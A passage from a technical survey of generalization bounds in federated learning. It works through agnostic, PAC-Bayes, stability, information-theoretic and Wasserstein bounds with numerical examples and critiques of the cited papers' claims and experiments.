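| Cross-entropy | Client 1 | Client 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the equal mixture | 0.288 | 0.837 | 0.562 |
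| Agnostic | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0.693 |

The agnostic model lowers the worst client's loss by 0.144 but raises client 1's by 0.405. Whether that is a good trade depends on how likely the model is to serve mostly clients like client 2.

The guarantee has a statistical price as well. It must hold for all mixtures in $\Lambda$ simultaneously, so the relevant $n_{\text{eff}}$ is the smallest one in the set, and $\ln(1/\delta)$ grows by the logarithm of the number of mixtures needed to approximate the set. If $\Lambda$ contains every mixture, the smallest $n_{\text{eff}}$ is the number of examples at the smallest client. (Mohri and colleagues call $n/n_{\text{eff}}$ the skewness and print its value in this case as the largest $1/n_k$, but by their own definition it is the largest $n/n_k$.)

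This makes the bound nearly useless for phones. *Communication-Efficient Agnostic Federated Averaging* (2021) notes that a phone typically has only a few hundred examples. If the phone with the fewest examples among a million has 300, and the class has $d = 10$, the complexity term is 0.54 and the chance term is 0.17.

Mohri and colleagues suggest grouping clients into larger domains or shrinking $\Lambda$. Their algorithm penalizes weights that are far from the clients' shares of the data, which has the same effect as capping the skewness at some value $r$ and so keeps $n_{\text{eff}}$ at or above $n/r$. With ten equally large clients and $r = 2$, $n_{\text{eff}}$ is at least half of $n$, and the set still includes every mixture that weights five of the clients equally and ignores the others.

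### Recent work on unknown mixtures

Tharakan and Fischione (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Fair and Personalized Decentralized Learning under Communication Constraints*, confirm that the number of clients is the cheap part of the price. They use a PAC-Bayes bound, which concerns a model drawn at random from a distribution $Q$ that training produces. The KL divergence from $Q$ to a distribution $\Pi$ fixed in advance takes the place of the class's richness. If one tunes the bound well, the allowance for the worst mixture of $K$ clients is

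$$\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\Vert\,\Pi) + \ln K + \ln(1/\delta)}{2\min_k n_k}}.$$

With a KL divergence of 5 and 100 examples at the smallest client, the allowance is 0.23 for 10 clients and 0.27 for 1,000. Raising the smallest client's sample to 1,000 lowers the allowance for 10 clients to 0.07. However, the method gives each client its own model, and the KL divergence covers all the models together. If $Q$ and $\Pi$ treat the clients' models as independent, the divergences add up. Ten models with a divergence of 5 each have a total divergence of 50, which raises the allowance with 100 examples to 0.53.

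Ordinary agnostic learning protects against the wrong mixture but still assumes that each client's sample accurately represents its distribution. *Communication-Efficient Distributionally Robust Federated Averaging with Multi-Source Data* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) relaxes that assumption too. Its method surrounds each client's empirical distribution with a ball of nearby distributions, measured by the Wasserstein distance, and minimizes the risk under the worst mixture of the worst distributions in these balls. If every ball contains its client's true distribution, any model's worst-case risk is an upper bound on its true risk, with no term for the richness of the model class.

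However, the balls have to be large. For high-dimensional data, the radius shrinks as $n_k^{-1/m}$, where $m$ is the number of dimensions, so halving the radius takes 1,024 times as much data when $m = 10$. When all the balls contain the true distributions, the worst-case risk of the trained model overstates its true risk by at most $L(2r+\Delta)$. Here $L$ limits how fast the loss changes with the data, $r$ is the largest radius, and $\Delta$ is the largest distance between two clients' distributions. Liu and colleagues note that more data reduce $r$ but not $\Delta$. The $\Delta$ term only limits how much the certificate can overstate the risk, though, and a model may well have low risk on clients whose distributions are far apart.

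Rahimi and Kalogerias (2026) point out in *FEDERAGE* that training against the worst mixture also requires a server that can reach every client and set its weight. They use "agnostic" differently, to mean that the server doesn't know how often each client takes part. They show that plain averaging then minimizes a risk that weights clients by that frequency. In their example with five clients, three take part with probability 0.3 and two with probability 0.05, so the two rare clients get 10% of the weight instead of 40%. Their remedy is to minimize the average loss plus a penalty for the worst share $\alpha$ of cases. They prove that this method converges, but the proof concerns the training loss and doesn't bound the generalization gap.

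### Two-level bounds for seen and unseen clients

All the bounds above concern mixtures of the clients that took part. To cover the participation gap too, Hu, Li and Liu (2023), in *Generalization Bounds for Federated Learning*, assume that the clients are independent draws from a meta-distribution, as Yuan and colleagues do. Let $K$ clients have $n$ examples each, let the loss lie between 0 and $b$, and let $\hat w$ be the model with the lowest empirical risk. With probability at least $1-2\delta$, its excess risk over all possible clients is at most

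$$c_1 b\sqrt{\frac{d}{Kn}} + b\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2Kn}} + c_2 b\sqrt{\frac dK} + b\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2K}},$$

where $c_1$ and $c_2$ are constants. The terms with $Kn$ come from sampling examples and the terms with $K$ from sampling clients. With 100 clients, 1,000 examples each, $b = 1$ and $\delta = 5\%$, the two chance terms are 0.004 and 0.122, so almost all of the uncertainty is about which clients took part.

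The bound has no term for heterogeneity, so it can't show whether more heterogeneity widens the participation gap. If all clients had the same distribution, the gap would be zero, but $\sqrt{d/K}$ would stay the same.

Hu and colleagues also prove faster rates, under which the excess risk can shrink, up to logarithmic factors, as $1/(Kn)$ for participating clients and as $1/(Kn) + 1/K$ for all clients. The averaging example has this form, with an excess risk of $s_2/(Kn) + s_1/K$. With 100 clients, the faster rate reduces the term that depends only on $K$ from the order of 0.1 to 0.01.

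The fast rates require the Bernstein condition, which says that the average squared difference between a model's predictions and the best model's is at most $B$ times the $\beta$-th power of the model's excess risk. When $\beta = 1$, as for squared loss with a convex class of models, any nearly optimal model must predict nearly the same as the best one. If two models disagree on many inputs but have almost the same risk, as when the labels there are nearly coin flips, it takes more data to tell which is better. As $\beta$ falls to zero, the rates return to $1/\sqrt{Kn}$ and $1/\sqrt K$.

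The condition must hold both for the mixture of participating clients and for the population of all clients. The proofs also assume a class of limited complexity, a loss that changes at a limited rate with the prediction, and exact minimization of the empirical risk. FedAvg with many local steps doesn't minimize the empirical risk exactly, and Hu and colleagues say that this adds an optimization error to the bound. For heavy-tailed losses, they obtain rates slower than $1/\sqrt{Kn} + 1/\sqrt K$.

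### Bounds that add a KL term for every client

Some recent bounds do include heterogeneity, by adding a divergence for each client. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Heterogeneity-Aware Client Selection for Federated Learning in Wireless Networks*, bound the generalization gap by several terms for training and sampling plus

$$\sum_{k=1}^K \mathrm{KL}(P_{\text{pop}}\,\Vert\,P_k),$$

where $P_{\text{pop}}$ is the population's distribution. If client $k$ has no examples of a class because $P_k$ gives it zero probability, while $P_{\text{pop}}$ does not, its divergence is infinite. One such client makes the whole bound infinite. Missing classes are where label skew does the most damage, so the bound is empty in the case where a user would most want one.

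It can also be vacuous under mild skew, because the sum has no client weights. The table compares it with the total variation distance for federations with equally weighted clients whose pooled data match the population exactly.

| Clients | Sum of KL divergences | Average distance, client to population | Distance, pooled data to population |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 clients, half with a 60/40 class mix and half with 40/60 | 2.0 | 0.10 | 0 |
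| 10 clients, each with 91% in its own class and 1% in each other class | 18.5 | 0.81 | 0 |
| 10 clients, each with a single class | infinite | 0.90 | 0 |

For a loss between 0 and 1, any allowance above 1 is useless, and all three sums exceed 1. The last column shows that none of these federations needs an allowance for a mismatch with the target. FedAvg loses accuracy on such data because of local training, an effect that no distance between the pooled data and the population can measure.

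The derivation of the KL term also has an error. The proof changes the distribution of all $n_k$ examples at a client but counts the divergence for only one, so a factor of $n_k$ is missing. As a result, the printed bound can fail. For example, suppose there is one client with 50% class 1, the population has 60%, and a fixed model is wrong on every class-1 example and right on all others. With plenty of data, its gap is 0.1. The KL divergence is only 0.020, and the other terms can be made negligible because the model never changes and the sample can be as large as we like.

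Pinsker's inequality, which Filatrella and colleagues state in their appendix, is a valid replacement. It bounds the total variation distance by $\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}/2}$, which is 0.1003 here, just above the true gap. A client's contribution can then be its weight times the smaller of 1 and $\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}/2}$, which stays finite when a class is missing. The distance between the pooled data and the population is never larger than the weighted average of the clients' distances, so if the server can estimate the pooled distance, using it gives a bound that is at least as tight.

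In Yang and colleagues' method, the server admits to each round only clients whose KL divergence, computed from class proportions, is below a threshold. Any client that lacks a class has an infinite divergence and never takes part. A client can lack a class by chance. With 50 random examples, it has a 61% probability of missing a class that makes up 1% of the population. If a rare disease appears only at specialist clinics that lack some common diagnosis, the rule excludes every example of it from training.

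In simulations with 80 clients, the method had higher test accuracy than FedAvg and three other methods on Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, and its accuracy fell toward FedAvg's as the threshold rose. One client in ten had perfectly balanced data, so the server always had suitable clients to choose from. The results support selecting balanced clients in that set-up, where it probably helps by reducing client drift, but they don't test the bound.

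## Bounds from how the model was trained

Bounds over a whole class of models give little information about large networks because they must hold even for the worst model in the class, whether or not training ever produces it. That model might memorize its training labels and be wrong on everything else. With 50,000 equally weighted examples, the complexity term $\sqrt{2d\ln(en/d)/n}$ from the previous section is below 1 only if the VC dimension $d$ is under about 9,300. A network that can fit every labelling of those examples has a VC dimension of at least 50,000.

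*Understanding Generalization of Federated Learning via Stability* (Sun, Niu and Wei, 2023) analyses the training algorithm, because a bound derived this way need not cover models that the algorithm never returns.

### Replacing one example

Stability measures how much the trained model depends on any single example. Let $A(S)$ be the model that an algorithm trains on the dataset $S$. Take one example at client $k$, draw a fresh one, $z'$, from the same client's distribution, and let $S'$ be the dataset with $z'$ in place of the old example. Then:

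1. $A(S)$ has never seen $z'$, so its expected loss on $z'$ is its expected loss on new data from client $k$.
2. $A(S')$ has trained on $z'$. Since $z'$ and the old example have the same distribution, its expected loss on $z'$ equals the expected training loss on that example.
3. The average of the difference $\ell(A(S);z') - \ell(A(S');z')$ over all training examples, with the clients' weights, is therefore exactly the expected generalization gap.

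If replacing one training example changes the loss on that example by at most $\varepsilon$ on average, the expected generalization gap is at most $\varepsilon$. This bound holds however much the clients' data differ, but it covers only new data from participating clients, because the replacement example comes from one of them.

In the averaging example with 10 clients and 100 points each, replacing one point moves the model by a thousandth of the difference between the old and new points. The calculation again gives a gap of $2s_2/(Kn) = 0.002$. The variance between clients, $s_1$, cancels.

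Sun and colleagues also state the result for the expected absolute difference between the two risks, but that version is false. A model that ignores the data has $\varepsilon = 0$, yet its empirical risk still varies from sample to sample.

### FedAvg, SCAFFOLD and FedProx

To bound $\varepsilon$, Sun and colleagues run each algorithm on two datasets that differ in one example at client $k$ and track the distance between the two models. They assume the following:

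- The loss changes by at most $L$ per unit of movement in the parameters, so no gradient is longer than $L$.
- Gradients change by at most $\beta$ per unit of movement.
- A single example's gradient typically lies within $\sigma$ of its client's average gradient.
- Every client takes part in every round, with weight proportional to its data.

Let $N$ be the total number of examples, $T$ the number of rounds and $a$ the sum of a client's step sizes in one round. Let $D_k$ be the total variation distance between client $k$'s distribution and the mixture of all clients. For FedAvg with a convex loss, the expected distance between the two final models is at most

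$$\frac2N \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} a(1+\beta a)\Big(2L D_k + \mathbb{E}\,\|\nabla R(w_t)\| + \sigma\Big),$$

and multiplying by $L$ bounds the change in loss. The factor $1/N$ arises because the replaced example has weight $1/n_k$ at its client and the client has weight $n_k/N$ at the server. The bracket bounds the length of the gradient on that example. It contains the gradient of the overall risk, the noise $\sigma$, and the difference between the client's gradient and the overall one. That difference is

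$$\nabla R_k - \nabla R = \sum_z \big(P_k(z) - P_\lambda(z)\big)\,\nabla \ell(w;z),$$

and since no gradient is longer than $L$, its length is at most $2LD_k$. This is where the clients' heterogeneity enters the bound.

If all clients have the same distribution, then $D_k = 0$ and, for constant step sizes, the bound has order $L(L+\sigma)T/N$, like the known bound for ordinary stochastic gradient descent. In this case, the bound grows with longer training and shrinks with more examples. The gradient of the overall risk shrinks as training converges, so algorithms that converge faster have a smaller bound.

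The table shows how the heterogeneity term grows with the number of rounds, where $D$ is the largest $D_k$:

| Algorithm | Convex loss | Non-convex loss |
|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | $TD/N$, constant steps | $T^{1/24}\log T \cdot D/N$, shrinking steps |
| SCAFFOLD | $T^{1/12}\log T \cdot D/N$, shrinking steps | $T^{1/8}\log T \cdot D/N$, shrinking steps |
| FedProx | $TD/N$, constant penalty | about $T^{c}D/N$, growing penalty |

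SCAFFOLD seems to have the better bound in the convex column, but only because its step sizes shrink and FedAvg's don't. In the non-convex column, both algorithms' step sizes shrink at the same rate, and after 1,000 rounds $T^{1/24}$ is 1.3 and $T^{1/8}$ is 2.4, so SCAFFOLD has the larger term. SCAFFOLD avoids another heterogeneity term, which appears in the convergence part of the bounds for FedAvg and FedProx. Sun and colleagues warn against ranking algorithms by these bounds, since the bounds omit constants and the best step sizes differ between algorithms.

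### A limit on the heterogeneity term

The bound grows in proportion to $D_k$, but the gap itself may not. No gradient is longer than $L$, so for a convex loss we can replace the whole bracket by $L$. The gap is then at most $2aTL^2/N$, however much the clients' data differ. Once $D_k$ reaches 1/2, the heterogeneity term alone is at least $L$, so the simpler bound is better.

For example, let $L = \beta = 1$, with 50,000 examples, 1,000 rounds and $a = 0.04$. The simpler bound is 0.0016 for any set of clients. If each client has one of ten equally common classes, $D_k = 0.9$ and the heterogeneity term alone is 0.0030. So the theorem can improve on the simpler bound when clients differ mildly, but not when they differ strongly.

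The distance $D_k$ compares joint distributions of inputs and labels, so it does not distinguish between kinds of heterogeneity. It is 0.4 at both clients in the label-skew example, where class 1 makes up 90% of one client's data and 10% of the other's, and also in the example where the clients share $P(x)$ but label inputs differently. The best shared rule has an error rate of 20% in the first example and 40% in the second, but this difference is in the empirical risk, so a bound on the generalization gap cannot capture it.

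Sun and colleagues ran a small experiment on MNIST digits to check the direction of the trend, but they didn't compute their bounds for a trained network. The assumptions fit neural networks poorly, because a network's gradients have no fixed maximum length over all parameters. However, Sun and colleagues note that the limit $L$ only has to hold for the models that training passes through.

### Averaging along the way: FedSWA

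Some researchers use stability to argue for new algorithms. *Improving Generalization in Federated Learning with Highly Heterogeneous Data* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) starts from stochastic weight averaging, which averages models from different stages of training to reach a flat region of the loss, where small parameter changes barely affect the loss. Its FedSWA method modifies FedAvg by shrinking each client's step size to a tenth of its starting value during a round and moving the server model 1.5 times as far as the clients moved on average. FedMoSWA also adds a drift correction to local steps, as SCAFFOLD does, but gives recent clients more weight in its estimate of the average gradient.

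With $H$ local steps per round and a non-convex loss, their bound on FedSWA's gap is

$$\frac{2L}{\beta N}\,e^{1+1/T}\,\tilde c\,(L + \sigma_g + \sigma), \qquad \tilde c = 1 + \frac1T\Big(2+\frac{1}{HT}\Big)^{H-1},$$

where $\sigma_g$ measures how much the clients' gradients differ. FedMoSWA's bound is the same except that $\tilde c$ doesn't multiply $\sigma_g$. The authors conclude that FedMoSWA reduces the effect of heterogeneity on the gap.

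The experiments use $H = 50$ and $T = 1{,}000$, so $\tilde c$ is about $5.6 \times 10^{11}$. With $L = \beta = 1$ and 50,000 examples, the term that contains only $L$ is already about 60 million for both methods.

A simpler argument gives a much tighter bound under the same assumptions. The theorem requires step sizes of at most $1/(\beta HT)$, so each step multiplies the distance between the two runs by at most $1 + 1/(HT)$, or at most $e$ over all $HT$ steps. The replaced example adds at most $2L/N$ times the step size at each step. The gap is therefore at most $2eL^2/(\beta N)$, or 0.0001 in this case. This bound holds for both FedAvg and FedSWA (the latter with a plain server average, as in the paper's proof), and it contains neither $\tilde c$ nor $\sigma_g$. The heterogeneity term therefore comes from the way the theorem was proved. The largest step size the theorem allows is also tiny,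 0.00002 for $\beta = 1$, while the experiments used values between 0.001 and 0.3.

The measured gains are large all the same. The table shows test accuracy on CIFAR-100 in percent, with 100 clients, ten per round, and three levels of Dirichlet label skew:

| Method | $\alpha=0.1$ | $\alpha=0.3$ | $\alpha=0.6$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 45.8 | 52.5 | 54.2 |
| SCAFFOLD | 44.3 | 50.3 | 52.3 |
| FedSWA | 50.3 | 55.5 | 59.8 |
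| FedMoSWA | 61.9 | 66.2 | 67.9 |

FedMoSWA's lead over FedSWA grows with the skew, from 8.1 points to 11.6, as the theorem suggests. But the theorem assumes every client takes part in every round. When Liu and colleagues tested that case, with ten clients and 300 rounds, FedMoSWA scored 63.2%, FedSWA 60.2% and FedAvg 58.2%. Most of the lead therefore appears where the theorem doesn't apply, probably because FedMoSWA copes better with outdated estimates from clients that rarely take part. They report test accuracy but not training loss, so we can't tell how much of the gain comes from a smaller generalization gap rather than better training.

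### Starting beyond the global model: relaxed initialization

Shen, Sun and Tao (2026), in *Rethinking the Personalized Relaxed Initialization in the Federated Learning*, change only the point where local training starts. In their method, FedInit, client $k$ starts round $t$ at

$$w^t + \rho\,(w^t - w_k^{t-1}),$$

where $w^t$ is the global model, $w_k^{t-1}$ is the client's last local model and $\rho$ is a small constant. The client thus starts slightly beyond the global model, on the side away from its own optimum. With $\rho = 0$ this is FedAvg, and the method needs no extra communication.

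In the client-drift example with optima at 0 and 1 and two local steps per round, FedAvg settles near 0.839, while the best point is 0.9. With $\rho = 0.08$, the model settles near 0.847. The two client losses are exact functions rather than averages over samples, so there is no generalization gap, and the improvement comes entirely from lower optimization error.

Their stability theorem nevertheless gives the method a smaller bound on the generalization gap, equal to FedAvg's bound multiplied by $(1+2\rho)^{-1/(1+cHL)}$, where $c$ sets the step size and $L$ is here the smoothness constant. The proofs need $\rho$ to be below about 0.084, so the reduction is at most about 14%, and it shrinks toward zero as the number of local steps $H$ grows. The bound has no term for heterogeneity, so the predicted relative reduction is the same at every level of skew. Heterogeneity appears in their bounds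 on the training error instead, although the abstract says that drift mainly affects generalization.

Shen and colleagues added relaxed initialization to several algorithms on CIFAR-10, with 100 clients, ten per round. They also gave each client its own colour distortion. Test accuracy in percent, without and with relaxed initialization, was:

| Method | $\alpha=0.6$ | $\alpha=0.1$ |
|---|---|---|
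| FedAvg | 78.8 → 83.1 | 72.5 → 76.0 |
| SCAFFOLD | 81.4 → 83.3 | 75.1 → 77.3 |
| FedDyn | 82.4 → 81.9 | 75.1 → 75.1 |
| FedCM | 81.7 → 81.8 | 73.9 → 73.7 |

Relaxed initialization helps FedAvg most and helps little with methods that already correct for client drift, such as FedDyn, which adjusts the local loss, and FedCM, which uses momentum. These results fit the simpler explanation that relaxed initialization works by reducing drift. If it made training more stable regardless of the algorithm, FedDyn and FedCM should benefit too. As with FedSWA, the experiments don't report the gap separately.

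### How much the model reveals about its data

Mutual information is another way to measure how much a model depends on its training data. If the model contained no information about its training examples, it would do equally well on new ones on average. For a loss between 0 and 1 and $n$ independent examples, the expected gap between training and test loss is at most $\sqrt{I/(2n)}$, where $I$ is the mutual information between the model and the whole training set.

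However, $I$ can be infinite even when the gap is tiny. In the averaging example, the model is an exact function of real-valued data, so the mutual information is infinite, but the out-of-sample gap is 0.002.

The supersample construction avoids this. It draws a pair of examples in place of each training example, and a hidden fair coin flip decides which of the two the model trains on. It then measures how much the model reveals about the flip to someone who can see the pair. A fair coin flip carries only $\log 2 \approx 0.69$ nats of information, so this amount is always finite. If the model reveals nothing about the flip, its expected loss is the same on both examples, so there is no generalization gap.

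Wang and colleagues apply this to clients as well as to examples:

1. Draw $K$ pairs of clients from the meta-distribution, and flip a coin $V_k$ for each pair to decide which client takes part.
2. For each client, draw $n$ pairs of examples, and flip a coin $U_{kj}$ for each pair to decide which example is for training.
3. Train the model $W$ on the chosen examples of the chosen clients.

For any loss between 0 and 1, the generalization gap over all clients is then at most

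$$\frac1K\sum_{k} \mathbb{E}\sqrt{2I(W;V_k)} \;+\; \frac{1}{Kn}\sum_{k,j}\mathbb{E}\sqrt{2I(W;U_{kj})}.$$

Each $I$ is conditional on the data of the pairs concerned. The first sum bounds the participation gap, and the second bounds the out-of-sample gap. The result requires only that the loss is bounded and that clients are drawn independently from one meta-distribution, so it covers networks trained by any algorithm. It doesn't cover clients that are absent for reasons related to their data.

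From this bound they derive the rate $1/\sqrt K + 1/\sqrt{Kn}$ by assuming that the total information about all the coins stays constant as clients join. They note this assumption and expect the true decay to be faster. If every coin can be recovered from the model, each of the bound's two terms is $\sqrt{2\log 2} \approx 1.18$ regardless of $K$ and $n$, and the bound is useless.

For some losses, averaging gives a better rate. With the squared loss and a single round of FedAvg, both terms gain an extra factor of $1/K$, because each local model has a weight of $1/K$ in the average. The participation gap in the averaging example, $2s_1/K$, also shrinks as $1/K$.

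### Computing the information

A network has too many parameters for anyone to estimate how much they reveal about the coin. Wang and colleagues therefore prove a second bound that uses only the model's loss on one example, which is a single bit when predictions are scored as right or wrong. The loss depends on the coin only through the model, so it can't reveal more about the coin than the model does.

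Suppose all clients have the same distribution, and a model makes no errors on training examples and errs on 20% of new ones. An error on the first member of a pair proves that the model didn't train on it, while a correct answer is weak evidence that it did. On average, knowing whether the model is right about the first member gives 0.075 nats of information about the coin that chose which member to train on. With no training errors, the bound on the population risk is this information divided by a constant that can be as large as $\tfrac12\log 2 = 0.347$. The largest constant gives a bound of 0.216, just above the true risk of 0.2.

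This version also handles identical clients correctly without special treatment. The loss on an unused example has the same distribution whether or not that client took part, so it gives no information about $V_k$. Wang and colleagues say that the first term vanishes when clients are identical, but it need not, because the whole model can still reveal whose data it was trained on. Dropping the term is still safe because the participation gap is zero.

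The bounds were computed for FedAvg on MNIST and CIFAR-10, with networks of about 170,000 and one million parameters, five local passes per round and 300 rounds. Each client received two slices of data sorted by label, so most clients had about two classes. The bounds stayed below 1 and close to the measured generalization gap. The version without the square root was much tighter on MNIST, where training error was small. The square-root version was tighter in most settings on CIFAR-10, where training error was larger.

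These are the most convincing numerical results for any bound in this section, but the computed square-root bound uses losses and is smaller than the original bound on the whole model, which nobody computed for these networks. Estimating the information also requires labelled examples that the model didn't train on, and anyone who has those can measure the gap directly, so the calculation is more useful for explaining the gap than for certifying a model. The experiment used only label skew. The theory also covers concept shift, but it contains no distance between clients, and heterogeneity affects the bound only through what the model reveals. Unlike the KL terms in the previous section, the bound can't become infinite because a class is missing.

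### Privacy as a guarantee

A model that reveals little about its data generalizes, so privacy should imply generalization. Differential privacy makes this precise. An algorithm is $\epsilon$-differentially private if changing one data point changes the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most $e^\epsilon$.

Wang and colleagues derive a bound of order $\sqrt{\epsilon'/K} + \sqrt{\epsilon/n}$ for $K$ clients with $n$ examples each, where $\epsilon'$ measures the privacy of the whole procedure and $\epsilon$ that of each client's local training. With $\epsilon = \epsilon' = 1$, 100 clients and 1,000 examples each, the bound is 0.19. But dividing by $K$ and $n$ is justified only if the privacy guarantee holds when all the data change at once, which is much stronger than the usual definition. Filatrella and colleagues use the usual definition, and their bound for a single round doesn't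 shrink as clients or examples are added. When it covers both clients and examples, their bound is 0.41 with $\epsilon = 0.1$ at both levels and 4 with $\epsilon = 1$. The generalization gap can't exceed 1 for a loss between 0 and 1, so only very strict privacy gives a useful bound under the usual definition.

### How far the model moves

Mutual information measures how well someone could detect which example the model trained on, but the generalization gap depends on whether that choice changes the loss. A model can reveal the choice through a tiny change in its parameters that has no practical effect on the loss.

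Filatrella and colleagues therefore replace information with the Wasserstein distance between the trained model's distribution when the coin is known and its distribution when it isn't. They use one coin for each node in their tree of clusters, clients and examples. If the loss changes by at most $L$ per unit of movement in the parameters, the gap is at most the sum over levels of $2L$ times the average distance at that level. For losses between 0 and 1, they show that their bound implies the bounds of Wang and colleagues. With fixed clients instead of random ones, it also implies a bound in *Heterogeneity Matters even More in Distributed Learning* (Kavian, Chor and colleagues, 2025).

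They evaluated the bound only for the averaging model with Gaussian data. Each level contributes $\frac{2}{\sqrt\pi}\,\sigma_l/N_l$, where $\sigma_l$ is the standard deviation at level $l$ and $N_l$ is the number of nodes at that level. With 10 clients, 100 points each and a variance of 1 at both levels, the bound is 0.114, twice the true gap of 0.057 for the absolute error. That is good by the standards of learning theory. The bound scales correctly with the number of clients and examples but gets looser as levels are added.

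There is no such calculation for a neural network. It would require the distribution of trained networks over many runs and a limit $L$ on how fast the loss changes with the parameters, which could be very large. As in Wang and colleagues' bounds, label skew and concept shift matter only through their effect on the trained model. If clients with different labelling rules push the model further in different directions, the trained model depends more on which clients take part, and the participation term grows.

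### PAC-Bayes bounds

A PAC-Bayes bound, like the one in the previous section, depends on how far the distribution of trained models, $Q$, is from a distribution $\Pi$ fixed in advance. The bound on the generalization gap is roughly $\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\Vert\,\Pi)/(2n)}$, plus a small term for the confidence level.

The method can work for large networks because the KL divergence measures how precisely training has to specify the parameters, not how many there are. Let $\Pi$ be a Gaussian around the initial parameters and $Q$ a Gaussian around the trained ones, both with standard deviation $s$. If training moved the parameters a distance $d$, the KL divergence is $d^2/(2s^2)$. With $d = 10$ and 50,000 examples, the allowance is 0.22 if the network still works well with random noise of $s = 0.1$ on every parameter. If it tolerates only $s = 0.02$, the allowance is 1.1, which is too large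 for the bound to be informative.

*Federated Learning with Nonvacuous Generalisation Bounds* (Jobic, Haddouche and Guedj, 2023) applies PAC-Bayes bounds to federated learning. Each client trains a randomized predictor on its own data and shares only the predictor. The global predictor built from these inherits a PAC-Bayes guarantee, and the paper reports bounds small enough to be informative. *Lessons from Generalization Error Analysis of Federated Learning* (2024) proves a bound for federated support vector machines that grows with the number of rounds.

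The examples must be independent, but they can have different distributions, so the bound holds however the clients differ, as long as the target distribution is the mixture of client distributions that supplied the data. The bound needs no term for the distance between clients, because disagreement about labels already raises the empirical risk of a shared model. If the model serves other clients, the bound needs an extra term to account for them.

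### A different "gap": federated against centralized training

*When Can Federated Learning Match Centralized Learning?* (2026) also uses PAC-Bayes theory and analyses a "generalization gap", but it uses the term for how much worse a federated model does than a centrally trained one. A federated model can do worse than a central one and still have a smaller gap between its error on training examples and its error on new ones. For example, a federated model might err on 5% of training examples and 20% of new ones, and a central model on 0% and 16%. The federated model is then 4 points worse on new examples, but its gap between training and new examples is 15 points, against 16 for the central model.

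The paper derives non-vacuous bounds on this difference and concludes that it is unavoidable when both methods have equal resources. Only more data can remove it, not larger models or more communication rounds. Collecting more data from existing clients is more efficient than adding new clients. *Scaling Law Analysis in Federated Learning* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion for equal compute, even when all clients have the same distribution and each method uses its best model size.

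"Necessarily" is too strong for federated learning in general, because FedAvg with one full gradient step per round matches central gradient descent exactly. The claim must therefore depend on how the analysis sets up the two methods. The scaling analysis also chooses the model size and computes the errors from generalization bounds, but a larger upper bound doesn't prove a larger error. The test on health facilities in Tanzania and Rwanda may be a counterexample, since the federated models did better than the pooled one at new facilities.

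The practical advice is still plausible because extra data narrow the generalization gap and can make up for a training shortfall, while a larger model does not by itself reduce drift.

### Following a small network through training

The last approach analyzes how training affects one particular network instead of proving a general bound. In *Understanding Convergence and Generalization in Federated Learning through Feature Learning Theory*, Huang, Shi and colleagues (2024) study a two-layer convolutional network on artificial data. Each input contains a signal, which determines the label, and noise, which is unrelated to the label. They track how much of each the network learns. A client that trains alone memorizes its noise and keeps a large test error, while FedAvg can bring the test error close to zero.

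A linear classifier shows the mechanism. Let the label $y$ be $+1$ or $-1$ and the input be $x = y\mu + \xi$, where the signal $\mu$ has length 3 and the noise $\xi$ has variance 1 in each of 10,000 dimensions. A client with 20 examples trains by averaging $y\,x$, which gives

$$w_k = \mu + \frac{1}{20}\sum_j y_j\,\xi_j.$$

The noise part has a length of about 22, much larger than the signal. The classifier gets all 20 training examples right, because each one's noise is part of $w_k$, but it misclassifies about 35% of new examples. If the server averages the models of 100 such clients, the signal stays the same, the noise shrinks to a length of about 2.2, and the error on new examples falls to about 1%.

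Label skew does no harm in this example, since $y\,x$ contains $+\mu$ for both classes. Concept shift can remove the benefit. If half the clients use the opposite labels, their signal is $-\mu$, the average contains no signal, and the shared model can only guess. If each of the 100 clients has its own signal, at right angles to all the others, averaging shrinks each signal to a hundredth and the error is about 48%. Huang and colleagues suggest giving clients with similar input features more weight in each other's averages. This would help when the signals are at right angles, but not when the labels are opposite, because those clients' inputs have the same distribution.

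The result explains more directly than any of the general bounds why sharing models can narrow the gap. However, it holds only for a small network and data with a simple structure, and it gives no numerical bound for a network trained on real images.

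## Does heterogeneity widen or narrow the gap?

Published results disagree. Sun and colleagues measured a larger generalization gap when clients' labels were more skewed. Kavian and colleagues, in *Heterogeneity Matters even More in Distributed Learning*, prove a bound that shrinks as clients differ more, and their measured gaps shrank too. Both groups trained small neural networks on MNIST digits and tested them on new data from participating clients. Much of the conflict arises because the groups stopped training at different points.

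### Results in which the gap widens

Sun and colleagues divided MNIST among ten clients. The skew level, from 0 to 1, set the fraction of the data that was split so that each client got only two of the ten digits. The rest was mixed evenly across clients. They trained a network with two convolutional layers and one fully connected layer, using FedAvg, SCAFFOLD and FedProx. Each run stopped when the training loss reached a target value, or after 1,000 steps. They measured the gap as the absolute difference between training and test loss.

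The gap grew with the skew for all three algorithms. It also grew as the target training loss fell, which the paper links to longer training. Some runs at skew levels 0.8 and 1 never reached the lowest targets, such as 0.005, so the curves for those targets lack the most skewed settings.

Gholami and Seferoglu (2025), in *Differentiated Aggregation to Improve Generalization in Federated Learning*, reach a similar conclusion from theory. They analyse a single round in which each client minimizes its own empirical risk and the server averages the models. The loss must be strongly convex with constant $\mu$ and smooth with constant $L$. For $K$ equally weighted clients, the bound on the expected gap is the average over clients of

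$$\frac{L}{\mu K^2}\,g_k + \frac{2}{K}\sqrt{\frac{L}{\mu}\,\delta_k\,g_k}.$$

Here $g_k$ is the expected gap of client $k$'s own model on its own distribution, and $\delta_k$ is how much worse the averaged model fits client $k$'s training data than that client's own model does. $\delta_k$ grows as clients differ more.

Gholami and Seferoglu conclude that when clients are identical, only the term with $K^2$ remains, so averaging divides the gap by $K^2$. But $\delta_k$ isn't zero for identical clients, because their samples differ. In the averaging example with ten identical clients, 100 points each and a variance of 1, each client's own gap is 0.02 and the averaged model's gap is 0.002, so averaging divides the gap by 10 rather than 100. The full bound is 0.0029, so the theorem holds here, but the term with $K^2$ alone is 0.0002, which is below the true gap.

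In one set of experiments with five clients on CIFAR-10, FedAvg reached 87.6% test accuracy on shuffled data and 46.5% on data sorted by label. The experiments measured only test performance, so the drop could come from a wider generalization gap, worse training, or both. When the server averaged the early layers every 50 steps instead of every 5, accuracy on the sorted data rose to 52.2%, and clients sent about 90% fewer parameters.

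### Averaged support vector machines

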